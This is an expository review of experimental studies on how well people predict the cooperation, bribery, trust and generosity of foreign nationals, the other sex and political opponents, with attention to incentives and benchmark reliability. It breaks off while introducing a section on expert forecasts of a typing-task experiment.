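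A small bonus for close guesses is a reasonable default for the typical cross-sample prediction, in which people guess what share of a group did something. It takes one sentence to explain and discourages careless and expressive answers. The bonus will usually improve accuracy only modestly, and a researcher with little money would often do better to spend it on a larger target sample, which makes the benchmark more accurate.

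## How well do people predict the behaviour of other nationalities?

People asked to predict how many Japanese or Indian strangers would cooperate in a game have usually met few people from the country in question. Most have an idea of its reputation, but guesses based on reputation can agree closely with one another and still be wrong.

In *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation* (2016), Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner had representative samples from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, 1,200 people in total, play a prisoner's dilemma online. Each pair played once and knew only each other's nationality. Participants chose whether to cooperate and stated how cooperative they expected their partner to be. They then rated their partner on traits that might explain this expectation, such as trustworthiness and generosity, and on traits with no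 obvious connection to it, such as sportiness and spirituality.

People in different countries largely agreed about which nations would cooperate, but their expectations correlated negatively with how cooperative people from those nations were. *Clichés about nations govern our actions*, an account of the study by the Max Planck Society, where both researchers worked, reports that participants often expected the Japanese to be very cooperative, but they weren't. Participants expected less of Israelis, who were quite willing to cooperate. The Japanese participants probably held back because they expected little cooperation from foreigners. If so, their reputation for politeness and teamwork at home was a poor guide to how they would treat a stranger abroad.

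The Max Planck account mentions no reward for accurate expectations, so it is safer to treat the predictions as unpaid. The study also covers only six countries, and two unrelated sets of six national averages would show a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. On its own, the study is good evidence that people's expectations were inaccurate, but weaker evidence that they were negatively correlated with actual behaviour.

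### Paid guesses about bribery in 18 nations

A larger experiment that paid for accurate predictions found the same reversal. In *Conditional bribery*, Dorrough, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 5,582 people in 18 nations (counting Hong Kong) play a bribery game online. A citizen who needed a licence could make the official payment or offer an official a cheaper "unofficial payment", which the official could accept or reject. An accepted bribe earned the citizen an extra €0.75 and the official an extra €0.50, but reduced the researchers' donation to the climate charity atmosfair. Everyone played both roles with a partner from each nation, including their own.

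After each decision, participants estimated what percentage of people from the partner's nation would offer or accept the bribe, so each person made 36 estimates. They picked one of ten ranges, such as 31–40%, and a correct pick could earn €1.75, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Bribery across nations*. But the researchers paid each person for only one randomly drawn decision or estimate. If decisions and estimates were equally likely to be drawn, each estimate had a 1 in 72 chance of counting, and a correct one was worth about two and a half cents on average. People therefore had little reason to think hard about their estimates, though they also had nothing to gain by lying.

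According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption*, participants expected 42% of Americans to accept a bribe, but 56% did. They expected 47% of Russians to accept, but 33% did. They therefore underestimated acceptance among Americans by 14 points and overestimated it among Russians by 14 points. They expected Russians to be 5 points more likely than Americans to accept, when Russians were 23 points less likely, so their estimate of the gap was off by 28 points. Across all 18 nations, expected acceptance correlated negatively with actual acceptance.

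Dorrough and colleagues compared each nation's average guess about each other nation with the actual rate. Guesses about foreigners missed by about 11 percentage points on average, while guesses about compatriots missed by 4 to 5. Part of this error arises because the actual rates were measured on only about 300 people per nation, so even a perfect guess would appear to miss by around 2 points. Errors were also smaller for nations culturally similar to the guesser's own.

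Köbis (2023) writes in a blog post about the study, *Behavioral Psychology, Transnational Bribery, and "Conditional Corruption"*, that participants "vastly overestimated" how often players from countries with a corrupt reputation would accept bribes. But the error for Russia was 14 points, not much bigger than the 11-point average for foreigners generally. The more remarkable result is that participants put the nations in the wrong order.

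### How widely do people share these expectations?

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when guessers rank the nations alike and close to 0 when their guesses are unrelated. When they compared each nation's average guesses, the correlation for bribe acceptance was 0.68, so Argentines, Italians and South Koreans had broadly similar ideas about which nationalities are more likely to take bribes.

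Individuals agreed far less. Among people from the same nation, the figure ranged from 0.20 in Argentina down to 0.02 in the United States, so the target nation explained only about 2% of the variation in Americans' estimates, even after allowing for some people guessing high or low about everyone. The stereotype is clear in the average of 300 people but weak in a single person's guess, so a study that reports only national averages can make people's shared beliefs look stronger than they are.

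The average guesses followed each nation's score on the Bribe Payers Index, a 2011 survey in which business executives rated how often companies from different countries pay bribes abroad. For each extra point toward corruption on the index's eleven-point scale, guessed acceptance rates were about 4 percentage points higher. Participants' beliefs therefore resembled those of the executives.

This makes it less clear what they got wrong. In surveys by Transparency International, which also publishes the index, 34% of Russians and 7% of Americans said they had recently paid a bribe for a public service. Participants who knew this and expected the game to show the same pattern would have guessed that more Russians than Americans would accept. They would have been wrong about the game but not about Russia. Their guesses were compared with the choices of online panel members, who decided whether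 to earn 50 cents at a charity's expense, with no risk of prison and no boss expecting a share. Köbis warns against drawing strong conclusions about real bribery from such an experiment. Some evidence, including a comparison of game behaviour and real conduct in Burkina Faso and Canada, suggests that bribery games reflect conduct outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish that the games rank nations correctly.

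Differences in the stakes don't seem to explain the reversal. The researchers converted the payments at ordinary exchange rates and, unlike Andre and colleagues in their world poll, didn't adjust for local prices. So the official's 50 cents bought about twice as much in Russia as in the United States, measured in Big Macs, which should have made Russians more willing to accept. Average support for the charity also ranged from 4.6 out of 7 in Japan to 6.2 in Argentina, but support was so weakly linked to refusing bribes that this difference would change acceptance by only a point or two.

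### Where the reputations may come from

A follow-up experiment, *Country Perceptions Shape Transnational Bribery and its Deterrence* (Siol, Dorrough and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the shared expectations match what people read. In it, 4,081 people in 20 countries played a version of the game in which the authorities might detect an accepted bribe, leaving both players with nothing. Participants could again earn a bonus for guessing how often people from each country offered and accepted bribes.

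They could also earn one for guessing the chance of detection in each country. The researchers had no official statistic for this, so they averaged estimates from 15 corruption researchers, giving more weight to the more confident ones. They had hoped to recruit 100 experts. The experts' average also set the real risk of detection in the game. Participants put the chance of detection at about 45% for India and South Africa and 53% for Japan and the United States. People from different countries agreed on the ranking, though somewhat less than they had about bribe-taking in the earlier study, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56.

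Siol and colleagues compared the guesses with a measure of how often and how strongly about 4,000 news and social media sources had linked each country with corruption since 2008. The measure gave less weight to older coverage. Participants expected more bribery and less detection in countries more strongly linked with corruption. Coverage over many years matched their expectations more reliably than coverage from the previous month or six months.

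If people get their impressions of foreign countries mostly from the media, and the same stories circulate everywhere, that would explain why they agree. But the evidence is correlational. Real corruption produces both headlines and suspicion, and journalists share their readers' stereotypes. The data also covered only English-language sources until 2020, which was most of the period. The measure can't show what a participant in Turkey or Brazil had read.

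Reputations can also mislead people about who enforces the rules. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in Bangladesh, China, Germany, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States for *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*. An investor could offer a public servant a bribe, and if the public servant accepted, a bystander lost 15 of their 25 points. In one version, a monitor from a named country could report the offer. A monitor who reported lost 5 points, and the investor had a 50% chance of losing 20, so a monitor who cared only about money would never report.

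Investors thought German monitors were the most likely to report, but American monitors reported more. The researchers didn't pay for these guesses. Picking the wrong country is also weak evidence of poor prediction, since most of the monitors that investors faced came from only four countries (Britain, China, Germany and the United States). The 2,506 participants were spread over nine countries, several roles and two versions of the game, so each country had far fewer monitors than the total suggests. If the true difference between Germans and Americans is small, a second sample could easily show Germans reporting more.

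### Compatriots are easier to predict

*In Wrong Anticipation*, a smaller study by Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), gives the clearest comparison between guesses about compatriots and guesses about foreigners. In the study, 400 German, Israeli and Palestinian students played the investment game, in which each investor had 10 units of money to send or keep. Before learning how much the investor had sent, the partners stated how much they expected to receive from the investor, and they earned nothing for being right.

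The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 90 students and then with 310. In the first run, each student made decisions about a partner from each of the three groups. In the second, the researchers used only each student's first decision, so that a student's answer about one group couldn't influence their answer about another. The table gives the averages, in units out of 10.

| Who guessed | About which investors | Guess, first study | Actual, first study | Guess, second study | Actual, second study |
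|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis | Israelis | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Israelis | Germans | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Palestinians | Germans | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Germans | Israelis | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Germans | Palestinians | 4.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
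| Germans | Germans | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Israeli and German students expected Palestinians to send less than 5 units, but Palestinians sent between 6 and 8. In the first study, Palestinian students expected 6.9 units from Israelis and got 2.9. Israeli investors sent each other only 3.9, though, and in the second study they treated Palestinians and fellow Israelis almost exactly alike. Goerg and colleagues argue that people expected foreigners to follow the same standard as people at home, and so could mistake a different standard for discrimination.

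On average, people predicted compatriots more accurately than foreigners. Their guesses about compatriots missed by an average of 0.6 units in the first study and 1.0 in the second, while their guesses about foreigners missed by 1.8 and 1.9. But German students in the second study underestimated fellow Germans by 1.9 units, almost as much as they underestimated Israelis. Each figure in the table comes from only about 15 to 18 people whose answers varied widely, so a difference of 2 units between a guess and the actual transfer can arise by chance. The largest errors probably reflect real misjudgement, but the small ones are weak evidence of it.

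The students knew which university their partners attended, such as Bonn or the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The comparison is fair because students were guessing about other students. However, their "compatriots" were people from their own campus, whom they should know better than they know their country as a whole. The researchers excluded Israeli Arab students, which made the groups more distinct than the populations they came from.

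The 18-nation study drew its samples from across each country, so it had no such advantage, but participants' guesses about compatriots were still less than half as far off as their guesses about foreigners. In the 125-country poll, Andre and colleagues found that people expected more cooperation from their compatriots in countries where more people did cooperate. This is the opposite of the pattern for foreigners in the 2016 study, and it suggests that people learn something true about the place they live in.

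A positive correlation does not show whether the guesses were too high or too low, though. Cooperation in the poll averaged 69% worldwide, so people could have greatly underestimated how cooperative their neighbours were.

### Predicting one stranger

Knowing a nation may not help someone guess what a particular person from it will do, which is a different task from guessing what share of the nation will do it. In *Predicting Trustworthiness Across Cultures* (Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki, 2021), 273 people in Lyon and Osaka, nearly all students, predicted the choices of 26 people recorded in Nice.

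Those 26 had played a game in which another player first chose whether to trust them. If trusted, they could roll a die, which paid them €10 and gave the first player a five-in-six chance of €12, or decline, which paid them €14 and the first player nothing. Sixteen of the 26 rolled.

The predictors saw either a photograph of the person, a silent video of them reading from a printer manual, or a silent video of them addressing the players whose trust they wanted. In France, a correct prediction paid €10 and an incorrect one €2, with two of the 26 rounds drawn for payment. The amounts in Japan were similar. These stakes were far larger than in the bribery study.

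| What predictors saw | Correct, France | Correct, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Neutral video | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| Video of the appeal | 49.9% | 52.3% |

French predictors were no better at judging French people than Japanese predictors were. Both groups did worse than someone who ignored the pictures and predicted "roll" every time, who would have been right for 16 of the 26 (62%). Predictors expected between 40% and 50% of the people they saw to roll, depending on the country and the type of picture, which is 12 to 22 points too low. They were too pessimistic about strangers in general, and the faces gave them too little information to correct this.

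The one exception was that Japanese predictors who watched the silent appeals said "roll" for 42% of the people who rolled and 36% of those who didn't, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. French predictors showed no such ability until the researchers added data from French participants who could hear the sound and so could use a spoken promise to roll as a clue. The researchers suggest that people from a distant culture watch faces and gestures more closely, while people from the same culture attend to the words. But this was the only clear success in six comparisons, and an earlier experiment had found the reverse, with Japanese participants able to pick out altruistic Japanese people from silent videos while French participants couldn't, so it remains unclear whether cultural distance helps or hurts.

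The study tests cultural distance more than beliefs about a nationality, because the researchers didn't tell predictors where the recordings came from. To reduce the influence of racial bias, they also used only recordings of people whom an independent coder had classified as white. A Japanese student may have guessed that the strangers were European, but wasn't told a nationality, such as French, to stereotype.

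Even someone who knew exactly how many of the 26 had rolled, but nothing about the individuals, would have guessed wrong about at least 38% of them on average.

### How reliable are the national benchmarks?

A guess about a nation may look wrong because the nation's behaviour was measured badly. Researchers disagree about how much countries differ. In the 125-country poll, cooperation ranged from 28% to 92% across countries. Yet Andre and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Spadaro and colleagues that pooled more than 1,500 cooperation studies and found no significant differences between societies. About 85% of those studies used students, 80% used Western samples, and their rules varied. Students in different countries may be more alike than their parents are, or the differences in rules may have hidden differences between nations.

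The size of the differences also depends on the game. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* tested 18,411 people with a single design. Among six of its nations (Argentina, Australia, Bolivia, Brazil, Canada and China), cooperation ranged only from 36% in China to 49% in Bolivia. Most of these samples had about 390 people, which gives each figure a standard error of about 2.5 points. When nations differ this little, there is almost no order to predict, and chance can easily make a sensible ranking wrong. Where differences are large, even crude knowledge helps. In the world poll, cooperation had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of a country's income per person, so ranking countries by income would have done far better than chance.

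Differences in translation can look like prediction errors. Suppose the Italian words for "unofficial payment" sound more innocent than the Korean ones. Italians will then accept more bribes in the game, and Korean predictors, who have read only the Korean version, will appear to underestimate how often Italians accept them. Goerg and colleagues used back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into the original language for comparison. For the 18-nation study, a translation agency translated the text and native speakers who worked in behavioural science checked it. Siol and colleagues used a large language model and had native speakers check the translations. These steps catch mistakes but can't guarantee that a phrase carries the same disapproval in every language. Alysandratos and colleagues wrote "side payment" instead of "bribe", which may reduce the problem.

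The samples also don't fully represent their nations. The panel company in the 18-nation study matched each sample to its country's population by age and gender but not by education, and 61% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The question asked about "participants from" a nation, but a Dutch predictor may well have pictured a policeman or a village clerk, while the benchmark came mostly from graduates who answer online surveys.

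## How well do people predict the other sex and the opposing party?

Exley and colleagues paid people to guess how women and men behave in economic games. The guessers expected a difference between the sexes in every game, but the players' choices rarely differed by sex. They made this mistake even though people should find the sexes easier to predict than foreign nations, since most have grown up and worked with both women and men but know few Russians or Japanese.

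### A difference that people expect in every game

Exley and colleagues (2025) reported 15 studies with 8,979 participants. In the two main studies, with British students and online participants, each of the 14 scenarios had one option that the researchers call "socially-oriented", meaning more generous or more equal. Examples include splitting ten points evenly, trusting a stranger and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Students could win £10, and online participants $2, for guessing a seven-point range that contained the true percentage.

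The table covers the seven games in which players decided about their own money. Each cell gives the percentage of women, then of men, who chose the socially-oriented option or were predicted to choose it.

| Game | Students, actual | Students, guessed | Online, actual | Online, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 32 / 32 | 32 / 23 | 60 / 46 | 43 / 30 |
| Dictator game, keeping everything creates more money | 16 / 13 | 29 / 20 | 46 / 36 | 41 / 28 |
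| Dictator game, better performer may keep everything | 15 / 18 | 28 / 19 | 38 / 37 | 38 / 28 |
| Ultimatum game | 70 / 74 | 51 / 42 | 76 / 77 | 53 / 42 |
| Trust game | 25 / 24 | 31 / 23 | 43 / 44 | 44 / 32 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 27 / 36 | 36 / 27 | 47 / 47 | 45 / 33 |
| Public goods game | 36 / 43 | 39 / 31 | 56 / 52 | 46 / 35 |

Predictors in both samples expected women to choose the socially-oriented option more often than men in every row, and also in the other seven scenarios, where a bystander with nothing at stake decides for the players. Across these 28 comparisons, the predicted gap ranged from 8 to 13 points and averaged 10.

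In 24 of the 28 comparisons, the actual difference between women and men was too small to distinguish from chance. Online, women were more generous in two of the dictator games, by 14 and 10 points. Among the students, men cooperated 9 points more in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed 16 points more as bystanders in the public goods game. None of these four differences appeared in both samples, and the average difference over all the comparisons is almost exactly zero.

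A single comparison can't rule out a modest difference. Each measured gap has a standard error of four to five points, so if women were five points more generous in some game, the study would usually miss it. The researchers report that predictors significantly overestimated the gap in 26 of the 28 comparisons, but that count appears to treat the measured gaps as exact. The 28 comparisons together are stronger evidence, because the gaps would be very unlikely to average zero if women were generally ten points more generous.

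Most of the error came from underestimating men, which predictors did in 26 of the 28 comparisons. Their guesses about women were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They were furthest off about bystanders, who divided money between two other people. Online, 81% of male bystanders chose the equal split, but predictors expected 42%. They also underestimated female bystanders, but by less (they expected 54%, and the actual figure was 82%).

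In the ordinary dictator game, the online participants expected women to be 13 points more generous than men, and the actual gap was 14 points. But they underestimated women's generosity by 17 points and men's by 16.

Under the seven-point range, people could report a difference of up to seven points that they didn't believe in. This may have enlarged the students' guessed gaps, which averaged only 8 to 9 points. Online participants had the same rule, but their guessed gaps of 10 to 13 points are harder to explain this way.

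### Does the belief survive a different question?

Most individuals' guesses, and not just the average, showed the belief that women are more socially oriented than men. In the games played for their own money, students rated women as more socially oriented 73% of the time, men 11% of the time, and the two as equal 16% of the time. The most common pattern was to rate women as more socially oriented in all 14 scenarios. Men and women both expected the difference. Women expected a larger one than men did, but this gap was statistically significant only among the students.

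Exley and colleagues also asked 399 new people, who made no choices themselves, to guess how men and women would choose, with the questions about each sex on separate pages. These participants expected women to be more socially oriented than men in all 14 scenarios.

In the version that hid the researchers' interest in sex differences, 400 people guessed how often members of 40 groups would share in a dictator game. The groups were defined by sex, age and income, such as women aged 25 to 34 earning between $50,000 and $74,999. Participants expected women to share about 8 points more often than men of the same age and income. The researchers note that this gap is larger than the 1.6 points expected between the youngest and oldest groups, and larger than the gap expected between any two neighbouring income brackets. The four gaps between neighbouring brackets were 5.8, 7.3, 2.1 and 3.4 points.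 If they all run in the same direction, participants expected the lowest and highest earners to differ by 18.6 points, more than twice the gap between the sexes.

Predictors also misjudged the difference between women and men when the stakes varied. Another 400 people chose between keeping 10 and giving a partner an amount that ranged from 2 to 100 across ten versions. About a fifth gave when the partner would receive 2, and more than half did when it was 100. Predictors expected women to give more than men in all ten versions, but the two behaved much alike in eight, and the small differences in the other two went in opposite directions.

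The belief extends to the workplace. In one study, 400 participants acted as employers and chose whether to pay two workers $3 each or give $6 to the one who had done better on a test. Among the women, 71% chose equal pay, as did 69% of the men. Participants then guessed that 72% of women and 52% of men had chosen it, which was nearly exact for women but 17 points too low for men.

Exley and colleagues also asked 1,001 Americans, who matched the population by age, sex and income, unpaid questions about general tendencies, such as whether women and men favour "decisions that achieve equality". These respondents, too, expected women to be more socially oriented on every question. Their responses confirm that the stereotype is widespread, but there is no benchmark for measuring how accurate the answers are.

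### Memories of generous people

Exley and colleagues suspected that people facing an unfamiliar game rely on memories of similar situations. They asked 399 people to guess how often women and men share in the dictator game, and then to think of someone they knew who was likely to give to others. Two-thirds thought of a woman, and the most common choice was the participant's mother. Those who thought of a woman had guessed that women share more often than men by 16 points, compared with 10 points for the rest.

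In a second study of 400 people, the guessed gap was larger among those who had spent more of their childhood with female carers and among those who said the women in their lives had been more generous than the men. This doesn't show that memories cause the belief, because someone who already thinks women are kinder may find kind women easier to remember.

An experiment with 1,600 people came closer to testing the cause. Everyone guessed how often the British students had split the money equally in the dictator game, where the true figure was 32% for both sexes. One group simply guessed, while a second group first read what the same students had done in two similar games. In one game, 16% of women and 13% of men chose the equal split, and in the other, 70% of women and 74% of men did. The second group had to report these four figures correctly before continuing.

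Two more groups read the same figures and then received money according to the past choices of two of those students, a man and a woman. For one group, the man had split equally and the woman had not, and for the other group it was the reverse.

| What participants saw before guessing | Guess for women | Guess for men | Guessed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8 | 42.9 | 11.9 |
| Figures from two similar games | 40.2 | 36.5 | 3.7 |
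| Figures, then a generous man and an ungenerous woman | 39.2 | 40.4 | −1.2 |
| Figures, then a generous woman and an ungenerous man | 44.4 | 35.9 | 8.5 |

The figures alone removed about two-thirds of the gap and brought both guesses closer to 32. Participants in the last two groups already knew how all the students had behaved in those games, so two more examples gave them no new information. But the examples moved the guessed gap by almost ten points, from slightly in favour of men to clearly in favour of women.

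The researchers interpret this as interference, in which a vivid recent experience crowds out other memories. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,598 new people, who saw the percentages again while meeting the two partners, so participants probably hadn't just forgotten the figures. Resentment could also explain the result. Someone who has just received nothing from a woman and $6 from a man may be briefly annoyed with women, which could lower their guess without changing what they remember.

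### When women and men do behave differently

Reviews of dictator games have generally found that women give somewhat more than men, while results for other games are mixed. Predictors who expect women to be more generous are therefore sometimes right about the direction of the difference, but they may still misjudge its size.

In the American experiment reported in *Gender differences in altruism*, women gave 0.55 more than men on a scale of 0 to 10, but receivers expected a difference of 1.72. Male and female receivers both overestimated how much women would give, by around one unit.

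The payment rule may explain part of this overestimate. Receivers earned the bonus for guessing one dictator's gift correctly, so the best answer was the most common gift, not the average one. Among the dictators, 49.6% of the men gave nothing and 48.3% of the women gave half. A receiver who knew these figures should have guessed 0 for a man and 5 for a woman, which were also the most common guesses. If all the receivers had answered this way, their average guesses would have differed by 5, nine times the true difference in average gifts, without anyone holding a false belief. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the exaggeration was a stereotype and how much was a sensible response to the bonus.

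Schniter and Shields (2024) found a larger real difference in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*. Ninety-four students in California played a prisoner's dilemma for at least two rounds. If both players chose "Split", they shared $10. If only one chose "Take All", that player got the full $10, and if both did, neither got anything. Then 422 people from around the world guessed, for money, how often male and female players had chosen "Split" in the first round.

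| | Guessed | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44.2% | 61.4% | −17.2 |
| Women | 63.9% | 86.0% | −22.1 |
| Gap | 19.7 | 24.6 | −4.9 |

Here people slightly underestimated the difference in cooperation between the sexes and greatly underestimated how cooperative both sexes were. Female predictors guessed a gap of 24.3 points, close to the measured gap, and male predictors guessed 15.5. But the measured gap comes from about 50 players of each sex and has a standard error of around nine points, so the true gap could easily be 10 points or 35.

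The same predictors also guessed what each of the 94 players had chosen. Some saw only an identification number, and others saw the player's sex, a photograph or a silent video a few seconds long. Guesses from photographs and videos were no more accurate than guesses from the word "male" or "female", so people probably learned little from a stranger's face beyond the stranger's sex.

Even that information has limited value. Most men and most women chose "Split", so someone who knew the true rates would predict "Split" for everybody and be right 74.5% of the time. Predictors who think most men choose "Take All" will tend to predict it for men, and be wrong more often than right. Predictors expected only 58.7% of the players to split in the first round. Their predictions were more accurate in the second round, after they learned what both players in each pair had done in the first.

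### How trustworthy are political opponents?

People guessing about the opposing party are prone to expressive responding, which means answering to show support for their own side rather than to report what they believe. Paying for accuracy reduces this but may not eliminate it. Only some studies of partisans compare guesses with actual behaviour, and many compare them with other people's opinions or feelings instead.

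*Political Identity and Trust* (Hernandez and Minor, 2015) tested predictions of behaviour in a trust game. It recruited 485 American Democrats and Republicans for a short survey that paid unusually well, about $400 an hour. The first player could take $5 for each player or leave the decision to the second. The second player could then choose $10 each, or take $14 and leave the first with nothing. Everyone made both players' decisions, then guessed what share of second players would choose $10 each. A guess in the correct tenth of the scale earned $3. Some participants learned that the other player was a Democrat or a Republican, and others learned nothing about the player's politics.

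Participants expected about 60% of second players to repay trust, and almost 80% did. Members of both parties thought Republicans were less trustworthy than Democrats, but Republicans repaid trust slightly more often. The evidence that people underestimated trustworthiness overall is much stronger than the evidence that they ranked the parties wrongly, because the slight difference between the parties could be chance in groups of this size.

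The party labels were also imprecise. The researchers took them from an earlier questionnaire and asked participants for their party again at the end of the survey. By then, 56 of the 238 Republicans whose behaviour set the benchmark no longer called themselves Republican, and 39 of those 56 said they were Democrats. Some may have changed their answer because of what they had just done in the game.

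A person's behaviour can also depend on who their partner is. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (2026) summarises research in which Americans cooperate less with political opponents than with their own side in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. A Democrat who expects Republicans to treat her badly may therefore be right about how they treat Democrats but wrong about how they treat people in general. Predictors need to know what the players knew about their partners. In the main versions of Hernandez and Minor's experiment, second players knew the first player's party.

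A recent experiment by Alain Cohn and Qingyi Wang of the University of Michigan, registered as Wang and Cohn (2025), *Affective Polarization*, also used measured performance. *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that Democrats and Republicans first completed tasks measuring cognitive ability and trustworthiness, and their results did not differ meaningfully. Participants nonetheless believed that members of their own party were about 20% better on both. The account mentions no reward for accurate beliefs, so some of that 20% may reflect loyalty. But loyalty is unlikely to explain all of it, since Burdea and Woon's participants rated the other party as less knowledgeable even when they could earn money for accuracy.

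### Opponents' opinions and feelings

Errors look much larger when people guess what their opponents think. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* reports two surveys in which people rated the importance of things such as fraud-free elections from 0 to 100. Democrats averaged about 90 and Republicans about 89. But Democrats expected their own party to give ratings 32 points higher than Republicans would in the first survey, and 39 points higher in the second. Republicans also expected their own party to give higher ratings than Democrats would.

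A benchmark of 90 leaves little room for overestimates, so people who are unsure will tend to guess too low. This could explain the difference people expected between the parties only if they were much less sure about their opponents than about their own side, and they may well have been. They may also have expected opponents to praise fair elections in a survey but act otherwise, which can't be tested against survey answers.

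Other studies of this kind have similar limits:

- Feelings: at least 70% of both Democrats and Republicans overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanised them, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*.
- Factual beliefs: many Democrats think Republicans commonly believe that humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time. About one in four Republicans does, and so does one in five Democrats, as WashU's *Viewing the world through partisan-tinted glasses* reports.
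- Group make-up: Ahler and Sood, in a chapter on how to measure such beliefs, explain that people often think a stereotypical trait is far more common in a group than it is, and that groups differ on it far more than they do. A guess about what share of a party's supporters are rich, for example, concerns who belongs to the party and says nothing about how its members behave.

In a survey of 240 Democrats and 106 Republicans by Curtis Puryear and colleagues, people overestimated how many of their political opponents approve of plainly immoral acts, such as cheating on a spouse. People still did so in a follow-up that paid for accuracy, according to Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide*. Few people approve of such acts, so unsure guessers will err upwards, just as they err downwards about fair elections.

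### Paying people to guess an opponent's estimate

Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, compared unpaid opinions with paid estimates on the same topics. They recruited 902 Americans on Mechanical Turk, 71% of them Democrats, and assigned each person one of two topics. In the first, participants said how far they agreed that temperatures in the United States had risen drastically over a century, then estimated how much warmer a randomly chosen state had been in the 2010s than in the 1950s. In the second, the opinion question was whether areas with more Black residents have more crime, and the estimate was how many times higher the homicide rate was in one state than in another. The two states were those with the third-highest and third-lowest shares of Black residents. Neither opinion statement made a claim about causes.

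Participants had 60 seconds to make their own estimate, so that they couldn't look up the answer. An exact estimate earned $2, minus 10 cents for each tenth of a degree or of a multiple they were off. They then guessed the estimate of one person who supported the other party, for up to $2 more.

The parties' opinions on global warming differed, but their paid estimates did not. Each party still expected its opponents' estimates to follow their public position, so predictors overestimated the difference between the parties' estimates. On crime, the parties differed in both opinions and estimates, and they guessed the size of the difference about correctly. People near the middle of the political spectrum predicted opponents' estimates best.

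The contrast between the topics is less firm than it sounds. In the preregistered test, the party difference in estimates was not reliably larger for crime than for warming. The warming bonus was also a weak incentive for accuracy. A miss of two degrees Fahrenheit earned nothing and the average miss was about three, so many people who were far off had no financial reason to come half a degree closer.

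Opinions and estimates can also differ because people use words differently. Two people may both think a state has warmed by two degrees, but only one may call that drastic, so the unpaid question partly measures how people use the word. Farjam and Bravo found only weak correlations, from 0.12 to 0.26, between people's opinions and their estimates. That fits this explanation as well as theirs, which is that partisans state views they don't fully hold.

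This study compares each prediction with another participant's estimate. It therefore shows whether people can predict what opponents will say when money is at stake, but not how those opponents act on climate or crime.

### Why guesses about votes come out so close

One paid study, Carlson and Hill's *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* (2021), found much smaller errors. It paired each participant with four real people who had answered the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Participants stated the probability that each person had voted for Donald Trump or for Hillary Clinton in 2016. They then learned facts about the person one at a time, such as race, state or party, and revised the probability after each. The researchers paid a small amount for accuracy on every answer.

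In *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, Carlson and Hill report that participants overestimated support for Trump by 2.3 points on average. Opposite errors partly cancel in that average, since Clinton voters' guesses leaned 3.5 points too far toward Clinton and Trump voters' guesses leaned 8.6 points too far toward Trump. Both errors are small compared with a 30-point gap over fair elections.

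Payment explains little of this. The researchers paid a random subset of participants, who were only slightly more accurate than the rest. The form of the question probably matters more. If respondents must name the candidate a stranger voted for, those who have no idea will be wrong about half the time, and the researcher may record a misperception. Letting them answer 50% allows them to report ignorance, which Carlson and Hill wanted to separate from error.

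The subject also makes the predictions look more accurate. The two candidates received nearly equal shares of the national vote, so a participant who knew nothing and answered 50% would show almost no bias on average. Answering 50% would produce an error of about 40 points for a value that nine in ten opponents hold. A fair test of the method would apply it to something rare, such as approval of adultery.

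Opposite errors cancel in an average, so individual predictions could be far off even when the average bias is small. Carlson and Hill check for this and find that people assigned a higher probability of voting for Trump did vote for him more often.

Participants guessed much more accurately as they learned more about a person. Knowing the person's party moved their guesses 30 points toward the truth, and knowing that the person was Black or Hispanic moved them 20 to 25 points. Knowing which problem the person considered most important for the country moved them 20 points, even though the answer didn't mention a party.

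The study compared participants' guesses with the votes people reported to an interviewer. A reported vote is closer to behaviour than an opinion about democracy is, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can check the report. Participants guessed about individuals drawn from the whole electorate, so the small average error doesn't show that Democrats understand Republicans, or the reverse. The bias was larger when participants had less in common with the person whose vote they were guessing.

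## Do experts and language models predict people better than the public does?

Most of the predictors so far were students, online workers or members of the public. By some measures, academics who run experiments predict the results better than these groups do, but their advantage is smaller than they expect.

### Forecasting a typing task

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to 18 treatments of about 550 people each, and the instructions differed only in one paragraph about the bonus. Workers without a bonus scored 1,521 points on average. A bonus of one cent per 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and ten cents raised it to 2,175. In other treatments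 the money went to the Red Cross, arrived weeks later or depended on a lottery. In some, the researchers offered no extra money but asked people to try hard or promised to show them how they ranked.

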